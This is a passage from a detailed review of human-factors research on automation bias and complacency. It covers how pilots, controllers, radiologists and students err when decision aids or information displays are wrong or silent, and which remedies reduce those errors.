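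One possible reason is that instructor pilots know more about icing, so a location suggests a response to them almost automatically. The status display would then work much like a recommendation, as the "Road closed ahead" sign does at a junction with only one other exit. Another is that the original difference depended on the particular displays, or on chance in groups of nine. The icing experiments on their own are not strong evidence that recommendations are worse, although failing to find a difference does not prove that there is none. The pooled analyses are better suited to estimating the average size of any difference.

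### Reliability and the cost of a wrong aid

If users adjust how much they check according to how reliable an aid has been, the difference between the two kinds of aid should depend on their reliability. Experiments that test only one level of reliability cannot show whether it does.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) tested two levels of automation in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*. Eighteen participants looked at a map of friendly and enemy units and decided which friendly unit should engage which enemy. The right answer depended mainly on the distances between the units. Participants also did a second task at the same time, and the attentional account predicts complacency under that condition.

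Participants worked without an aid and with each of four aids. The information aid listed the possible pairings of units and the distances between them. The three decision aids had higher levels of automation. One ranked all the pairings, one gave only the best three, and one gave a single recommendation. The aids were right either 60% or 80% of the time.

An unranked list can be wrong only if some of its entries are false. A decision aid can also be wrong when every distance is correct, if it puts a poor pairing at the top or leaves out the best one. In either case, participants could still use the map to check the aid's output.

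Participants chose correctly 89% of the time without an aid, but only 70% of the time when an aid was wrong. As in the icing experiment, people did well with the raw data alone, so the data were good enough for them to catch many of the aids' mistakes. Correct aids sped up participants' decisions.

When the aids were right 80% of the time, errors lowered accuracy more with each of the three decision aids than with the information aid. Errors also lowered accuracy when the aids were right 60% of the time, but no difference appeared between the two kinds of aid.

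One of the decision aids, the ranked list, contained every option but still did more harm than the unranked information when it was wrong. This suggests that ranking alone works as a weak recommendation.

#### Why the gap appeared at 80%

The attentional account can explain this pattern because it predicts that complacency grows with both an aid's reliability and the amount of work the aid does. At 60% reliability, users see so many errors that they place little trust even in a single recommendation.

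Someone who weighs the value of a check against the effort could behave in the same way. The formula from the control-room illustration gives an average saving of 18 points per check at 80% reliability and 36 points at 60%. Suppose that checking a recommendation under time pressure takes effort equivalent to 25 points, while checking an information display takes only 10 because the user is already reading the distances. The user should then check only the information display at 80% reliability, but both at 60%. The effort values are invented, but the example shows that a gap between the two displays at high reliability is not by itself evidence of complacency.

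Neither explanation easily accounts for the harm from wrong information at 60%. If users were checking more at that level, they should have caught more of the errors. They may have used the distances in the list because measuring them on the map took too long. A false distance then leads to a wrong choice even if the user has thought carefully about every option.

#### Whether the aids were worth having

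An aid that causes errors when it is wrong may still improve accuracy overall. In this experiment that would have been difficult. Suppose that participants chose correctly 70% of the time whenever an aid was wrong, at both levels of reliability. To match the unaided 89% overall with an aid that was right 80% of the time, they would have needed to choose correctly on about 94% of the cases in which it was right:

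0.8 × 93.75% + 0.2 × 70% = 89%

With an aid that was right 60% of the time, even perfect accuracy on the cases it got right would have given only 88% overall. Such an aid could be worth having only for the time it saved. The 70% is an average over several aids, so the break-even point would differ somewhat between them, and would be higher for the decision aids if they did more harm when wrong.

Rovira and her colleagues advised designers who cannot guarantee fully reliable decision automation to provide information automation or other tools that let users inspect the raw data. Their results support this advice better at 80% reliability than at 60%, where an information aid also impaired performance when it was wrong.

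A similar battlefield experiment also found that unreliable decision automation reduced accuracy more than unreliable information automation, whether people worked for 10 minutes or 30. It also slowed their responses more, but only in the 30-minute task. Slower responses suggest that people noticed a problem and spent time on it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they followed the aid without thinking.

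### Two failures that are not equivalent

All these comparisons depend on what the experimenter counts as one failure. A false status report and a false recommendation don't always come from the same fault, and one can be easier to recover from than the other. In a visual search task, such as the one that Galster, Bolia and Parasuraman (2002) used, an information cue is wrong if it directs the user to the wrong place, and a decision aid is wrong if it advises the wrong response. The user can recover from a misplaced cue by searching the rest of the display, but may stop searching early after receiving wrong advice.

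| Experiment | Failure of the information aid | Failure of the decision aid |
|---|---|---|
| Crocoll and Coury | False status of an aircraft | Wrong response advised |
| Layton and colleagues | None, since the weather data were sound | Poor route that treated a forecast as certain |
| Sarter and Schroeder; McGuirl and Sarter | Wrong location of the ice | Response unsuited to the actual icing |
| Galster and colleagues | Cue to the wrong place | Wrong response advised |
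| Rovira and colleagues | False entry in a list of distances | Poor pairing recommended or ranked first |

Suppose a sensor reports ice on the tailplane as ice on the wings. A status display shows the wrong location, and a command display using the same sensor recommends the response to wing ice. Pilots using either display face the same fault, so if one group stalls more often, the form of the output is a plausible reason. The icing experiments come close to this arrangement because ice in each location requires a different response.

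If the sensor is right but the program that chooses the response contains a mistake, a command display will give bad advice while a status display will still be correct. In an experiment with this fault, the status group will do better because its aid did not fail, so the comparison doesn't measure reliance. The result is still relevant to a buyer, who has to consider everything that can go wrong with a product.

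A recommendation can be wrong more often than an information display because the program must also choose a response. If the sensors locate the ice correctly 90% of the time, and the program then chooses the right response 90% of the time, the status display is right in 90% of cases and the command display in about 81%. Experimenters usually set both aids to the same overall reliability, which is the proper way to test whether users behave differently. But their results may therefore understate the advantage of information displays in real systems, where the recommendation is likely to be less reliable.

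Failures can also differ in their consequences. A wrong recommendation always points to a wrong action, but wrong information may not, because a false distance in a long list changes the user's choice only if it makes a poor pairing look like the best. If an experimenter plants one false distance and one false recommendation and counts each as one failure, users of the information aid will make fewer errors even if both groups trust their aids completely. To avoid this, the experimenter has to choose false information that would lead a trusting user to the same wrong action as the false recommendation.

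Even two failures with the same consequences may not be equally easy to detect. A pilot who feels the controls shaking can compare this with a display that shows ice on the wings. With a command display that recommends lowering the nose, the pilot must first work out which kind of ice would call for that response before comparing it with the shaking. This extra step might cause more errors with the command display even when pilots pay just as much attention to the evidence. The remedy would be to show the diagnosis next to the recommendation.

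This possibility makes it more important to know whether a recommendation replaced the information or was added to it. Sarter and Schroeder's command group did not see the location of the ice, so its disadvantage could come from the missing information, the recommendation, or both. In the flight-planning experiment, every pilot had the same weather data, but the poor proposal still narrowed the search for alternatives. This is better evidence that a recommendation itself has an effect, although it comes from one case with ten pilots in each group.

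### Decisions without a record of looking

The experiments mainly test the claim about errors. Crocoll and Coury, Sarter and Schroeder, and Rovira's group all found some support for it, but McGuirl and Sarter did not. There is less evidence on the claim about looking at raw data, because most of the researchers measured what people decided and did not record which data they consulted.

In Rovira's task, participants who accepted a poor pairing received the same score whether or not they had looked at the map, so the scores do not show whether they checked it. Participants decided faster with correct aids, but this could be because the choice was easier or because they had stopped checking.

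Another difficulty with the icing experiments is that much of the contrary evidence reached the pilots through their hands and seats, so even a perfect record of their eye movements would have missed it. A pilot who reverses a response because it is not working must have noticed how the aircraft was behaving, so McGuirl and Sarter's finding about reversals implies that the pilots with the confidence display were using at least some raw data after they acted. Whether they had used it before they acted is unknown.

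Layton and colleagues came closest to observing the process. They asked the pilots to think aloud and had them choose which weather maps to display and which routes to draw. This showed that one pilot had studied the radar before asking for a route, while another had started from the computer's proposal. But a pilot who drew fewer routes may still have examined the maps closely and concluded that the proposed route was good enough. In that case, a design that drew more attention to the maps would not have changed his mind.

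## How often users err when an aid is silent or wrong

Other studies measured how often people err when an aid fails, without comparing recommendations with information displays. The researchers had an aid give a false message, or no message about a real problem, and counted the resulting mistakes. Only some included the necessary comparison group of people who worked without the aid.

### Pilots who shut down an engine

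In 1992, Mosier, Palmer and Degani gave flight crews an engine emergency in a simulator. The crews had to shut down the more badly damaged of two engines. According to Skitka, the automated monitors indicated that one engine was worse, and the traditional instruments indicated the other. Some crews used a paper checklist, and others used an electronic one that automatically sensed the state of the aircraft. Of the crews with the electronic checklist, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those with the paper one. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives the same percentages.

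This is a fairer measure of commission errors than most, because both groups could make the same error. A quarter of the crews using paper made it, so the checklist can explain only the 50-percentage-point difference between the groups. Simulator studies with full crews tend to be small, so that difference is a rough estimate.

In the 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, pilots flew a simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The pilots missed up to 55% of the automation failures that occurred without an alert. The alerting system also gave a false warning of an engine fire, and all the pilots shut the engine down ("virtually all", in Aviation Today's account).

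The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other indicators of an engine fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They knew the right procedure, so reteaching it would probably not have helped.

When the pilots explained their decisions, 67% recalled supporting evidence that had not been there. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, calls this "phantom memory" and reports that it also appeared in a 2001 study of air crews. She suggests that experience can lead pilots to see what they expect. A real fire would normally set off several indicators, so a pilot who believes the alert expects the other indicators to show a fire too.

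Some of the pilots may have glanced at the indicators and seen what they expected rather than what was there. Others may never have looked, and constructed the memory only when someone asked for their reasons. The pilots' recollections can't be used to tell these cases apart, but they do show that a user's own report is poor evidence of what the user checked.

Aviation Today raises another possibility, that the pilots doubted themselves more than they trusted the computer. A pilot who has not been following events closely may assume he has missed something. This would still produce a commission error, but being more sceptical of computers might not prevent it.

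### Students with and without an aid

The 1998 study had no group of pilots flying without automation to compare its omission rate against. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people with and without an aid, using the 80 students who tracked a target while watching gauges and a map. Students with the aid responded to 59% of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it responded to 97% of the same events. One passage in Skitka's NASA report gives 65% for the aided group, but the report's average of 2.44 missed events out of six works out to 59%.

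Students with the aid also followed about 65% of its six false directives, although they knew that the gauges and map were always accurate. Only one student followed none, and 46% followed five or six. Students without the aid received no directives, so this rate has no comparison group.

According to the published abstract, people without the aid outperformed those who had it. That is true of the events on which the aid failed. Over all 100 events, the students with the aid did better, and Skitka's averages show where they gained and lost:

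| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right prompt | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 | +11.2 |
| Gave no prompt | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 | −2.3 |
| Gave a false directive | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 | −3.9 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 | +5.0 |

The scores for the 12 failures are calculated from the average errors and the totals. The rows are not strictly comparable because Skitka counted any response to an unannounced event, even a wrong one, as noticing it.

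A correct prompt raised the students' rate of correct responses by about 13 percentage points, while a silent failure lowered it by 38 points and a false directive by 65. One silent failure therefore cancelled the benefit of about three correct prompts, and one false directive cancelled the benefit of about five. If failures were split evenly between the two kinds, the aid would not be worthwhile if it handled fewer than about 80% of events correctly. This assumes that students would rely on a worse aid just as much and that all events matter equally, whereas in a real cockpit a missed fire matters far more than a late radio call.

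On average, the students underestimated the aid, thinking it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who thought it failed more often made fewer errors of both kinds, perhaps because distrust made them check, or because checking showed them more of the failures. Skitka summarizes the result the other way round, saying that those who found the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but her correlations do not support this.

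Students who believed that the aid made them more accurate, or that it relieved them of responsibility for monitoring, made more errors of both kinds, with correlations from 0.44 to 0.66. This fits the responsibility account better than the authority account, since a student could leave the monitoring to an aid without thinking it especially good. The attentional account does not easily explain why students with the aid tracked the target no better than those without it. Any attention they withdrew from the gauges did not visibly improve their performance on this competing task.

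In the aircraft version of Skitka's scenario studies, 70 students read about an engine emergency modelled on the one from 1992. The computer and the gauges indicated faults in different engines, and the students saw how reliable each source was before choosing. Skitka scored a choice as +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average over 18 choices was 0.01, and most students followed the more reliable source.

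Skitka concludes that commission errors come from a failure to check. However, the students had no other task and no deadline, and they got the gauge readings from the text. A pilot who has read the gauges in an emergency might still discount them. The average also doesn't show that some students favoured the computer and others the gauges.

### Cancers that the computer did not mark

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software for mammograms, the X-ray images used in breast screening, is a purer example of an aid that alerts without recommending. It was information automation because it marked features that might indicate cancer, while the reader decided whether to recall the woman for further tests. The versions in these studies preceded today's AI readers, so their results do not estimate current error rates.

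*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) reports an experiment in which 20 film readers judged 60 cases with CAD. Thirty of the cases contained cancer, and the researchers chose them so that the software was wrong about half. Another 19 readers later judged the same cases without CAD. Readers without CAD detected 46% of the cancers that the software had left unmarked, while readers with CAD detected 21%.

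The readers had the whole film in front of them when they missed these cancers, but they apparently took the absence of a mark as evidence that there was nothing to find. The cancers were also hard to see, since readers without CAD missed more than half of them.

The researchers added the second group to clarify unexpected results from the first. They did not assign readers to the two groups at random, so some of the difference could reflect the readers' skill. The test set also differed from ordinary screening, where cancer is rare and the software would get most cancers right.

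In *Automation Bias in Medical Decision Making* (2005), the same team points out that the software could also make both errors on one mammogram, by missing a cancer and falsely marking another area. A reader who dismisses the false mark may then feel that the film has been properly checked.

The evidence that false marks caused commission errors is weaker. Such errors are also hard to count in breast screening, because a reader can make the right decision about a woman for the wrong reason. If a false mark on harmless tissue leads the reader to recall a woman who has an unnoticed cancer elsewhere, the recall would still be counted as correct. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008) compared counting correct recalls with following the reader's judgement of each lesion in *CAD in mammography*.

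An aid can also make some users less accurate without changing the average result. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *CARS report CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers*, a standard analysis of an earlier trial found that computer-aided detection (CAD) had no net effect on the detection of lesions. A further analysis found that CAD had both benefits and harms, depending on how good the reader was at detecting cancer and how difficult the case was. A hospital that looked only at the average could conclude that the software had no effect, even while it caused some readers to miss cancers.

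### Wrong advice and missing advice

The engine, gauge and mammogram studies differ too much to show whether a silent aid or a wrong one does more harm. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, compared the two failures in a single task, diagnosing faults in a process-control simulation. The aid gave correct advice for several trials so that participants would depend on it. It then failed for the first time, giving wrong advice to one group and no advice to another. A control group worked without the aid throughout.

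Participants took longer to make the diagnosis and lost some accuracy when the advice was missing, but they lost far more accuracy when it was wrong. Wickens and colleagues treat the loss from wrong advice as automation bias and that from missing advice as complacency. Later failures might have looked less harmful, because participants would have been warier by then.

The result applies to an aid that helps with diagnosis. A user who expects advice about a fault can notice that none has arrived and start working on the problem. With a silent alarm, the user can't tell whether the plant is healthy or the alarm has missed something. Missing advice in a diagnosis task might therefore do far less harm than a missed alarm.

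### Which part of an aid leads to which error

Users make omission errors when an aid fails to announce a problem, but its silence can mislead them only if they expect it to announce problems, which is a form of information automation. CAD recommended nothing, yet its users missed many more of the unmarked cancers than people without it did. The students' monitoring aid did recommend actions, but it gave no recommendation for the six events it failed to announce. The students missed those events because they had relied on the aid to alert them.

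A commission error starts with a message that calls for an action, most plainly a recommendation. If an aid presents data without suggesting what to do, users have to decide for themselves, which gives them a chance to notice that something is wrong. This may be why the evidence for commission errors is weaker in the mammography studies, where marks showed readers where to look but left the decision to them.

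Commission errors are less closely tied to recommendations than omission errors are to alerts. The false message in the 1998 cockpit study named a state, an engine fire, so it counts as information automation by the wording test. It still led to commission errors because pilots associate a fire with one response. Each event in the student task also had a single trained response, and some of the false directives came with a false report that a gauge was in its red zone. The report may have misled the students as much as the advice did.

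These results make it hard to argue that decision automation is worse in general. Removing a navigation unit's turn instructions would keep a driver from following a wrong one into Mill Street, but the driver would be no safer when the unit fails to report a closed road.

The total harm from each kind of failure also depends on how often it occurs. At the rates in the student experiment, ten silent failures would reduce the number of correct responses by 3.8, and one false directive would reduce it by 0.65. If silent failures were that much more common, a designer who addressed only false directives would be working on the smaller problem, even though each false directive does more harm.

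Recommendations might still increase omission errors indirectly. Someone used to following directives may check the gauges less overall, and so miss more of the events that the aid fails to signal. None of these studies tested this. An experimenter could give one group alerts that name a state and another group the same alerts with a recommended action, then compare how many events each group misses when the aids are silent. If the group with recommendations missed more, that would restore some support for the broader claim.

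### A second person, a briefing and a reminder to verify

Skitka's second study used the same simulated flight task to test three remedies for automation bias: working in pairs, a briefing about the bias, and the word "Verify" next to every directive. The 144 students worked as 48 individuals and 48 pairs. Across all conditions, participants missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six false directives.

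A second crew member made no significant difference to either error. If two people had watched independently, each as carefully as someone working alone, both would have missed only about 10% of the unannounced events (0.31 × 0.31) instead of about 31%. The co-pilots also had to solve two-digit multiplication problems, which may have kept them from watching the gauges. The crew members may also have relied on each other or on the aid. A related NASA simulation found the same errors in pairs of pilots but had no solo pilots for comparison.

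During training, the experimenters told one group that they could verify the aid's directives and two other groups that they must. They also explained to one of those two groups what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them.

| Training | False directives followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Could verify | 3.84 |
| Must verify | 3.31 |
| Must verify, with a briefing on the errors | 2.59 |

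Only the briefing significantly reduced how often students followed false directives, and those who received it still followed 43% of them. The briefing had no effect on omission errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report the same pattern in the published version of the study.

The two errors may differ because they come from different functions of the aid. A directive arrives at a particular moment, and a person who remembers the briefing can check it then. When the aid misses an event, nothing prompts a check, so the person has to keep scanning the gauges throughout the flight. Even people who have been briefed to do this don't know when the next failure will come.

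The word "Verify" did not reduce either type of error. It appeared only with a directive, so it could hardly have prevented omissions. It also appeared with every directive, right or wrong, so it did not help the students decide which ones to doubt. A reminder might work better if it were tied to the aid's current confidence, which McGuirl and Sarter's display showed.

The study had about eight crews in each combination of conditions, so it could have missed a modest benefit from the reminder or the second crew member. The students also had little at stake. According to Mosier, pilots in the 1998 study who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors.

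The wording of a warning may matter too. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports three later experiments where people searched mammograms with CAD. Telling them beforehand about the software's drawbacks had no effect in the first experiment. A stronger warning with fuller instructions reduced over-reliance in the second, and the reduction was similar in the third, where cancers were rarer.

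## Experiments that record what users look at

A briefing or a stronger warning can reduce commission errors. To find out whether it does so by making people look more, researchers have to record what users look at. Most have used an eye tracker or a screen that hides each item of raw data until the user clicks on it.

### Eye tracking and click-to-reveal screens

An eye tracker films the eyes and calculates where on the display they are pointing. The eyes rest on one spot for a fraction of a second, which is called a fixation, and then jump to the next. Researchers divide the display into areas, such as a gauge or the radar picture, and count the fixations in each. They don't have to change the display, so the method doesn't make checking take more effort.

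A fixation shows where the eyes pointed but not what the person took in. People can notice things at the edge of their vision, such as a needle that starts to move, without fixating on them. People also get some evidence by touch, as in the icing experiments.

On a click-to-reveal screen, the reading for a tank or flow meter appears for a few seconds when the user clicks on it. The computer logs which readings each person opened, and when. Because readings stay hidden until clicked, the log is firm evidence of which ones a person did not look at, but weaker evidence of which ones they did, since a person can click out of habit while thinking about something else.

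Clicking to uncover a reading also takes more effort than glancing at it. If people skip checks to save effort, they should check less on a screen with covered readings than on an ordinary control panel. But a covered reading may remind them that checking is part of the job. The checking rates in these experiments are therefore a poor guide to how often people check in a cockpit where every gauge is visible. Comparisons between groups who used the same screen are more reliable.

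### From missed failures to eye movements

Research on complacency began with counts of missed failures. In the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, participants who monitored an automated system while doing two flight tasks detected 33% of its failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when it varied. Participants who only monitored the system detected nearly all of them.

The failures were therefore easy enough for someone watching to notice. The experimenters did not record where participants looked, so it is unclear why the busy participants with constant automation missed failures. The obvious explanation is that they were not watching, but they could also have looked at the wrong moments, or looked and failed to register the failure.

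Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tracked the eye movements of air traffic controllers who had an aid that pointed out conflicts, meaning pairs of aircraft on course to pass too close to each other. When the aid failed to point out a conflict, the controllers who missed it had fixated on the radar less than those who detected it. This links an omission error to reduced looking among professionals. The aid identified conflicts but left the response to the controller, so people can neglect raw data even without a recommendation. However, the controllers chose how much to look at the radar, and those who looked less may also have been less skilled, or busier at that moment.

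Duley and colleagues (1997) ran a stronger test by superimposing the displays so that participants' eyes would fall on the automated task anyway. Participants still monitored the automation poorly, which suggests that looking elsewhere is not the only reason people miss failures.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, connect that result with a 2007 simulator study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens. Pilots in that study looked at the indicator showing their flight computer's mode but still made an error about the mode. Both findings suggest that people can look at information without taking it in.

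Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, also found that controllers performed significantly worse with imperfect automation, although their eye movements to freely manoeuvring aircraft did not differ. The controllers were not responsible for those aircraft, so the eye-movement finding covers only part of the traffic they could have neglected.

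### The life-support simulation

Much of the detailed evidence on commission errors comes from Manzey's group in Berlin and a simulation called AutoCAMS. It imitates the life-support system of a spacecraft, which keeps oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits. Occasionally a valve leaks or sticks, or a sensor breaks. The following then happens:

1. A master alarm lights up and a clock starts.
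2. An automated aid displays its diagnosis, such as a blocked valve. Some versions also list the actions to take, or carry them out once the operator agrees.
3. The operator can check the diagnosis by opening tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent readings, each of which stays visible for ten seconds.
4. The operator sends a repair order. If it is the wrong one, the alarm stays red and the operator has to control the system by hand until a correct repair is complete.

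Operators also have to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appears. The participants were engineering students who had practised for about four hours before they first used the aid. The experimenters told them that the aid could fail and warned them to check its diagnoses.

To score how well operators checked each diagnosis, the researchers worked out which readings a person needs to confirm it. This follows Moray and Inagaki's proposal that calling operators complacent requires a standard to compare them against. An operator who opens three of the four readings needed for a diagnosis scores 75%. Simple faults need two readings and harder ones need three or four. The hardest need two readings and two trial adjustments to the system, because the readings alone fit more than one fault. Only readings opened between the alarm and the repair order count,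 so an operator who looked at the right tank just before the alarm gets no credit for it.

A low score is clearly a departure from the experimenters' instructions but, as in the control-room example, it need not be irrational.

#### Whether poor checkers make the errors

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) found that 21% of participants followed the aid when it gave a wrong diagnosis. They had looked at less of the relevant data than the participants who caught the mistake.

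In the same year, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey reported a much higher rate with a similar task in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. Of 23 participants, 74% followed a wrong diagnosis on the last of 14 faults. The rates in the two experiments differ so much that neither should be treated as typical.

In the second experiment, the aid diagnosed the first nine faults correctly. During those faults, students who later caught its wrong diagnosis opened 89% of the relevant readings on average, while those who later followed it opened 49%. The students who followed it were therefore already checking poorly before the aid made a mistake, as the attentional account predicts. This is a correlation, however, and students who understood the system better may have both checked more and recognised contradictions more easily.

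Checking did not predict omission errors in the same way. The aid twice failed to signal a fault, and Bahner and colleagues compared the participants who noticed the first of these faults with those who missed it. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they had looked at the system during quiet periods or in how thoroughly they had checked diagnoses. With so few participants, the comparison could have missed a moderate difference.

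### Three routes to a commission error

About 20% of the participants who followed the wrong diagnosis in that experiment had opened every reading they needed to reject it. Researchers can't tell from a click log whether these participants understood the readings and overruled them or opened them without taking them in.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey separated the two in *Misuse of automation* by questioning people immediately. Their 88 students used an aid that diagnosed each fault and carried out the repair once the student confirmed the diagnosis. The last diagnosis of the session was wrong. As soon as a student accepted or rejected it, the program stopped and the experimenters asked what the aid had proposed, which readings the student had opened, and how those readings related to one another.

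Eleven students had accepted the wrong diagnosis, and they had reached it by three routes:

| Route to the error | Opened all the necessary readings | Could report the contradiction | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not looking | No | Not applicable | 6 |
| Looking without seeing | Yes | No | 4 |
| Discounting what they saw | Yes | Yes | 1 |

Three of the four students who looked at the readings without noticing the contradiction said that the nitrogen flow was at its standard level. That would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but the actual flow was much lower. The fourth could not recall how two readings were related, although the log showed that he had opened both. The student who knew about the contradiction gave no clear reason for following the aid.

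A poor answer could also come from forgetting. However, only four of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis could not recall all the readings they had checked, so the questions were not especially hard. That comparison is slightly unfair, because people remember a contradiction more easily if they noticed it. The three students who reported a normal nitrogen flow may also have read the true figure and then misremembered it to fit the diagnosis, much as pilots in the 1998 cockpit study remembered signs of a fire that were not there. Students were asked the questions within moments of deciding, which left little time for their memories to change but does not rule it out.

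#### Weak and strong automation bias

The three routes only partly match Jovchevski and colleagues' distinction between weak and strong automation bias. The six students who left readings unopened showed weak bias, and the one who knew about the contradiction but followed the aid anyway showed strong bias. The other four fit neither definition, because they consulted the evidence but were not aware of what it showed.

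This affects how blame is assigned. Jovchevski's group associate weak bias with negligence and strong bias with deference to the machine, and they see that deference as a threat to the user's autonomy and duty to exercise judgement. The four students are harder to call negligent because they had done the check the experimenters asked for, and they had not knowingly deferred to the machine either. A supervisor auditing the log would have found nothing wrong with their work.

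Jovchevski's group recommend tools that add "epistemic friction" by making the user stop and reflect before accepting the aid's output. A compulsory click on each reading would be a crude way to do this. It would have forced the six non-lookers to open the data, but the other four had already made all the clicks. Asking operators to type in the nitrogen flow before they see the diagnosis might help more, because they would have to read the number.

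Only one of the 11 errors came from discounting, so the attentional account fits most of them. But the sample is tiny, and even if discounting caused as many as 40% of such errors in general, a group of 11 could still include only one case. Participants in the simulation also had little reason to discount the readings, because the researchers chose faults whose readings unequivocally contradicted the false diagnosis. Discounting may be more common with mammograms or weather forecasts, which are open to interpretation, because a user who has studied one can reasonably wonder whether the computer's interpretation is better.

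### One diagnosis and three kinds of aid

One of the most direct tests of whether recommendations reduce checking also used AutoCAMS. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2008) gave people one of three aids and found that about 43% followed the first wrong diagnosis, whichever aid they had. The 2012 article appears to contain the full report of this study, since the first of its two experiments has the same design and overall rate. Its second experiment is the one with 88 students, so these publications should not count as four separate pieces of evidence.

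Fifty-six students took part, 14 in each of four groups. One group worked without an aid throughout. The others had an aid for three 40-minute blocks, during which it diagnosed 18 faults correctly. The aid then misdiagnosed a fault.

| What the group received | Sent the wrong repair order for the last fault | Average time to a correct repair order, with the aid working |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 1 of 14 | Longer than with an aid |
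| Alarm and diagnosis | 6 of 14 | 28.3 seconds |
| Alarm, diagnosis and recommended actions | 7 of 14 | 28.5 seconds |
| Alarm, diagnosis and actions carried out on approval | 5 of 14 | 20.9 seconds |

The group whose aid gave only a diagnosis made commission errors at a rate of 42.9%, and the two groups whose aids also selected actions had the same combined rate (12 in 28). Manzey and colleagues had expected more errors with the more automated aids. On this evidence, adding a recommended action to a diagnosis makes no difference to commission errors.

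The groups were too small to rule out a real difference. A rough 95% range for the difference between the diagnosis-only group and the other two groups is −32 to +32 percentage points. An effect large enough to matter to an airline could fall well within that range. The result is still evidence against the idea that recommendations have an enormous effect in every task.

#### What the groups checked

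On average, participants opened 93.5% of the necessary readings while the aid was working, and the three groups did not differ significantly. Over time, they kept opening the necessary readings but opened fewer of those that were only useful, which looks more like learning to check efficiently than growing careless.

For the hardest faults, however, the group whose aid carried out the repair completed fewer of the checking steps than the other two groups. Its members usually opened the readings but skipped the trial adjustments needed to tell similar faults apart. Only their aid took over the control actions after a diagnosis, and Manzey and colleagues suggest that they got used to leaving these actions to the computer and did the same when checking.

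This group also sent correct repair orders about eight seconds sooner than the others. Manzey and colleagues interpret this as quicker acceptance of the diagnosis. But some of the difference may be the time the others needed to find the repair in a menu, since this group only had to approve it.

People with recommended actions took almost exactly as long as people with a diagnosis alone. The recommendation therefore had no visible effect on checking, which declined when the computer began to carry out the actions. The group that checked least also made the fewest commission errors, although the difference could easily be chance.

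An earlier AutoCAMS study suggests the opposite. Lorenz and colleagues (2002) compared an aid that recommended actions with one that carried them out unless the operator vetoed them. Operators with the veto aid spent more time checking diagnoses. But they had a fixed interval in which to object, which left them spare time, while the other operators were under more pressure to act. Manzey's group also mention strong practice effects, which make the comparison hard to interpret.

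#### The diagnosis did most of the work

All three aids in Manzey and colleagues' experiment supplied a diagnosis, and each diagnosis pointed to a particular repair. "Blocked valve" describes a state, but it works much like an instruction for an operator who has learned which repair goes with which fault. The experiment therefore could not show whether people check more when an aid leaves the diagnosis to them.

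The group without an aid had the same alarm and readings but no diagnosis, and 13 of the 14 people in it identified the last fault correctly. The error rate was 7% in this group, 43% when the computer interpreted the data, and no higher when it also recommended a response. If the same happens in other tasks, the important boundary may lie within information automation, between showing people the readings and telling them what the readings mean. A proper test would have included a group that saw the readings combined or highlighted, but without a conclusion.

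Lost skill cannot explain the errors, because the aided groups identified about as many faults in a final block without the aid as they had before using it.

In this experiment too, most people who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened all the necessary data (11 of 18), while the other seven had left some of it unopened. The researchers did not question them afterwards, but they measured how long each person spent per reading. People who caught the wrong diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while people who missed it kept to their usual pace.

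The steady pace suggests that they had not noticed a contradiction, but someone who saw a strange reading and dismissed it at once would have been just as quick. The others probably took longer because they had noticed the problem, so telling operators to look at each reading for longer might not help.

### Experience of failure

Warnings that the aid could fail did not prevent any of these errors. Actual failures had more effect. In the experiment with 88 students, the aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Only two of these 44 accepted another wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the other 44, who had not seen one before.

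Reichenbach and colleagues also varied the number of correct diagnoses before the final wrong one:

| Correct diagnoses before the last, wrong one | Followed it, no earlier failure | Followed it, one earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

The attentional account predicts that a long run of correct diagnoses will make people careless. In this experiment, people who had not experienced an earlier failure made fewer errors after 20 correct diagnoses than after five, although the difference was not significant. This result does not support the prediction, but the sessions lasted at most about two hours, and real operators may take months to become careless.

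In the longer sessions, students who had experienced an early failure of the aid opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% among those who had not. They kept checking at this rate even as their trust in the aid slowly recovered, so asking operators how much they trust an aid may be a poor way to find out how carefully they check it.

It is less clear whether the benefit for errors lasts as long. Nearly all of it came from the short sessions, where the early failure had happened only half an hour before. After 20 correct diagnoses, the difference was practically nil, at three errors against two.

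Experiencing one kind of failure also did little to protect participants against another. In the experiment by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, half of the participants practised with an aid that missed two of ten faults. During the main session, they opened more readings while everything seemed normal. When the aid first missed a fault, 18% of them missed it too, compared with 80% of the participants who had only heard that failures might occur. But the training had no effect on how thoroughly they checked the aid's diagnoses, or on how many followed the wrong diagnosis.

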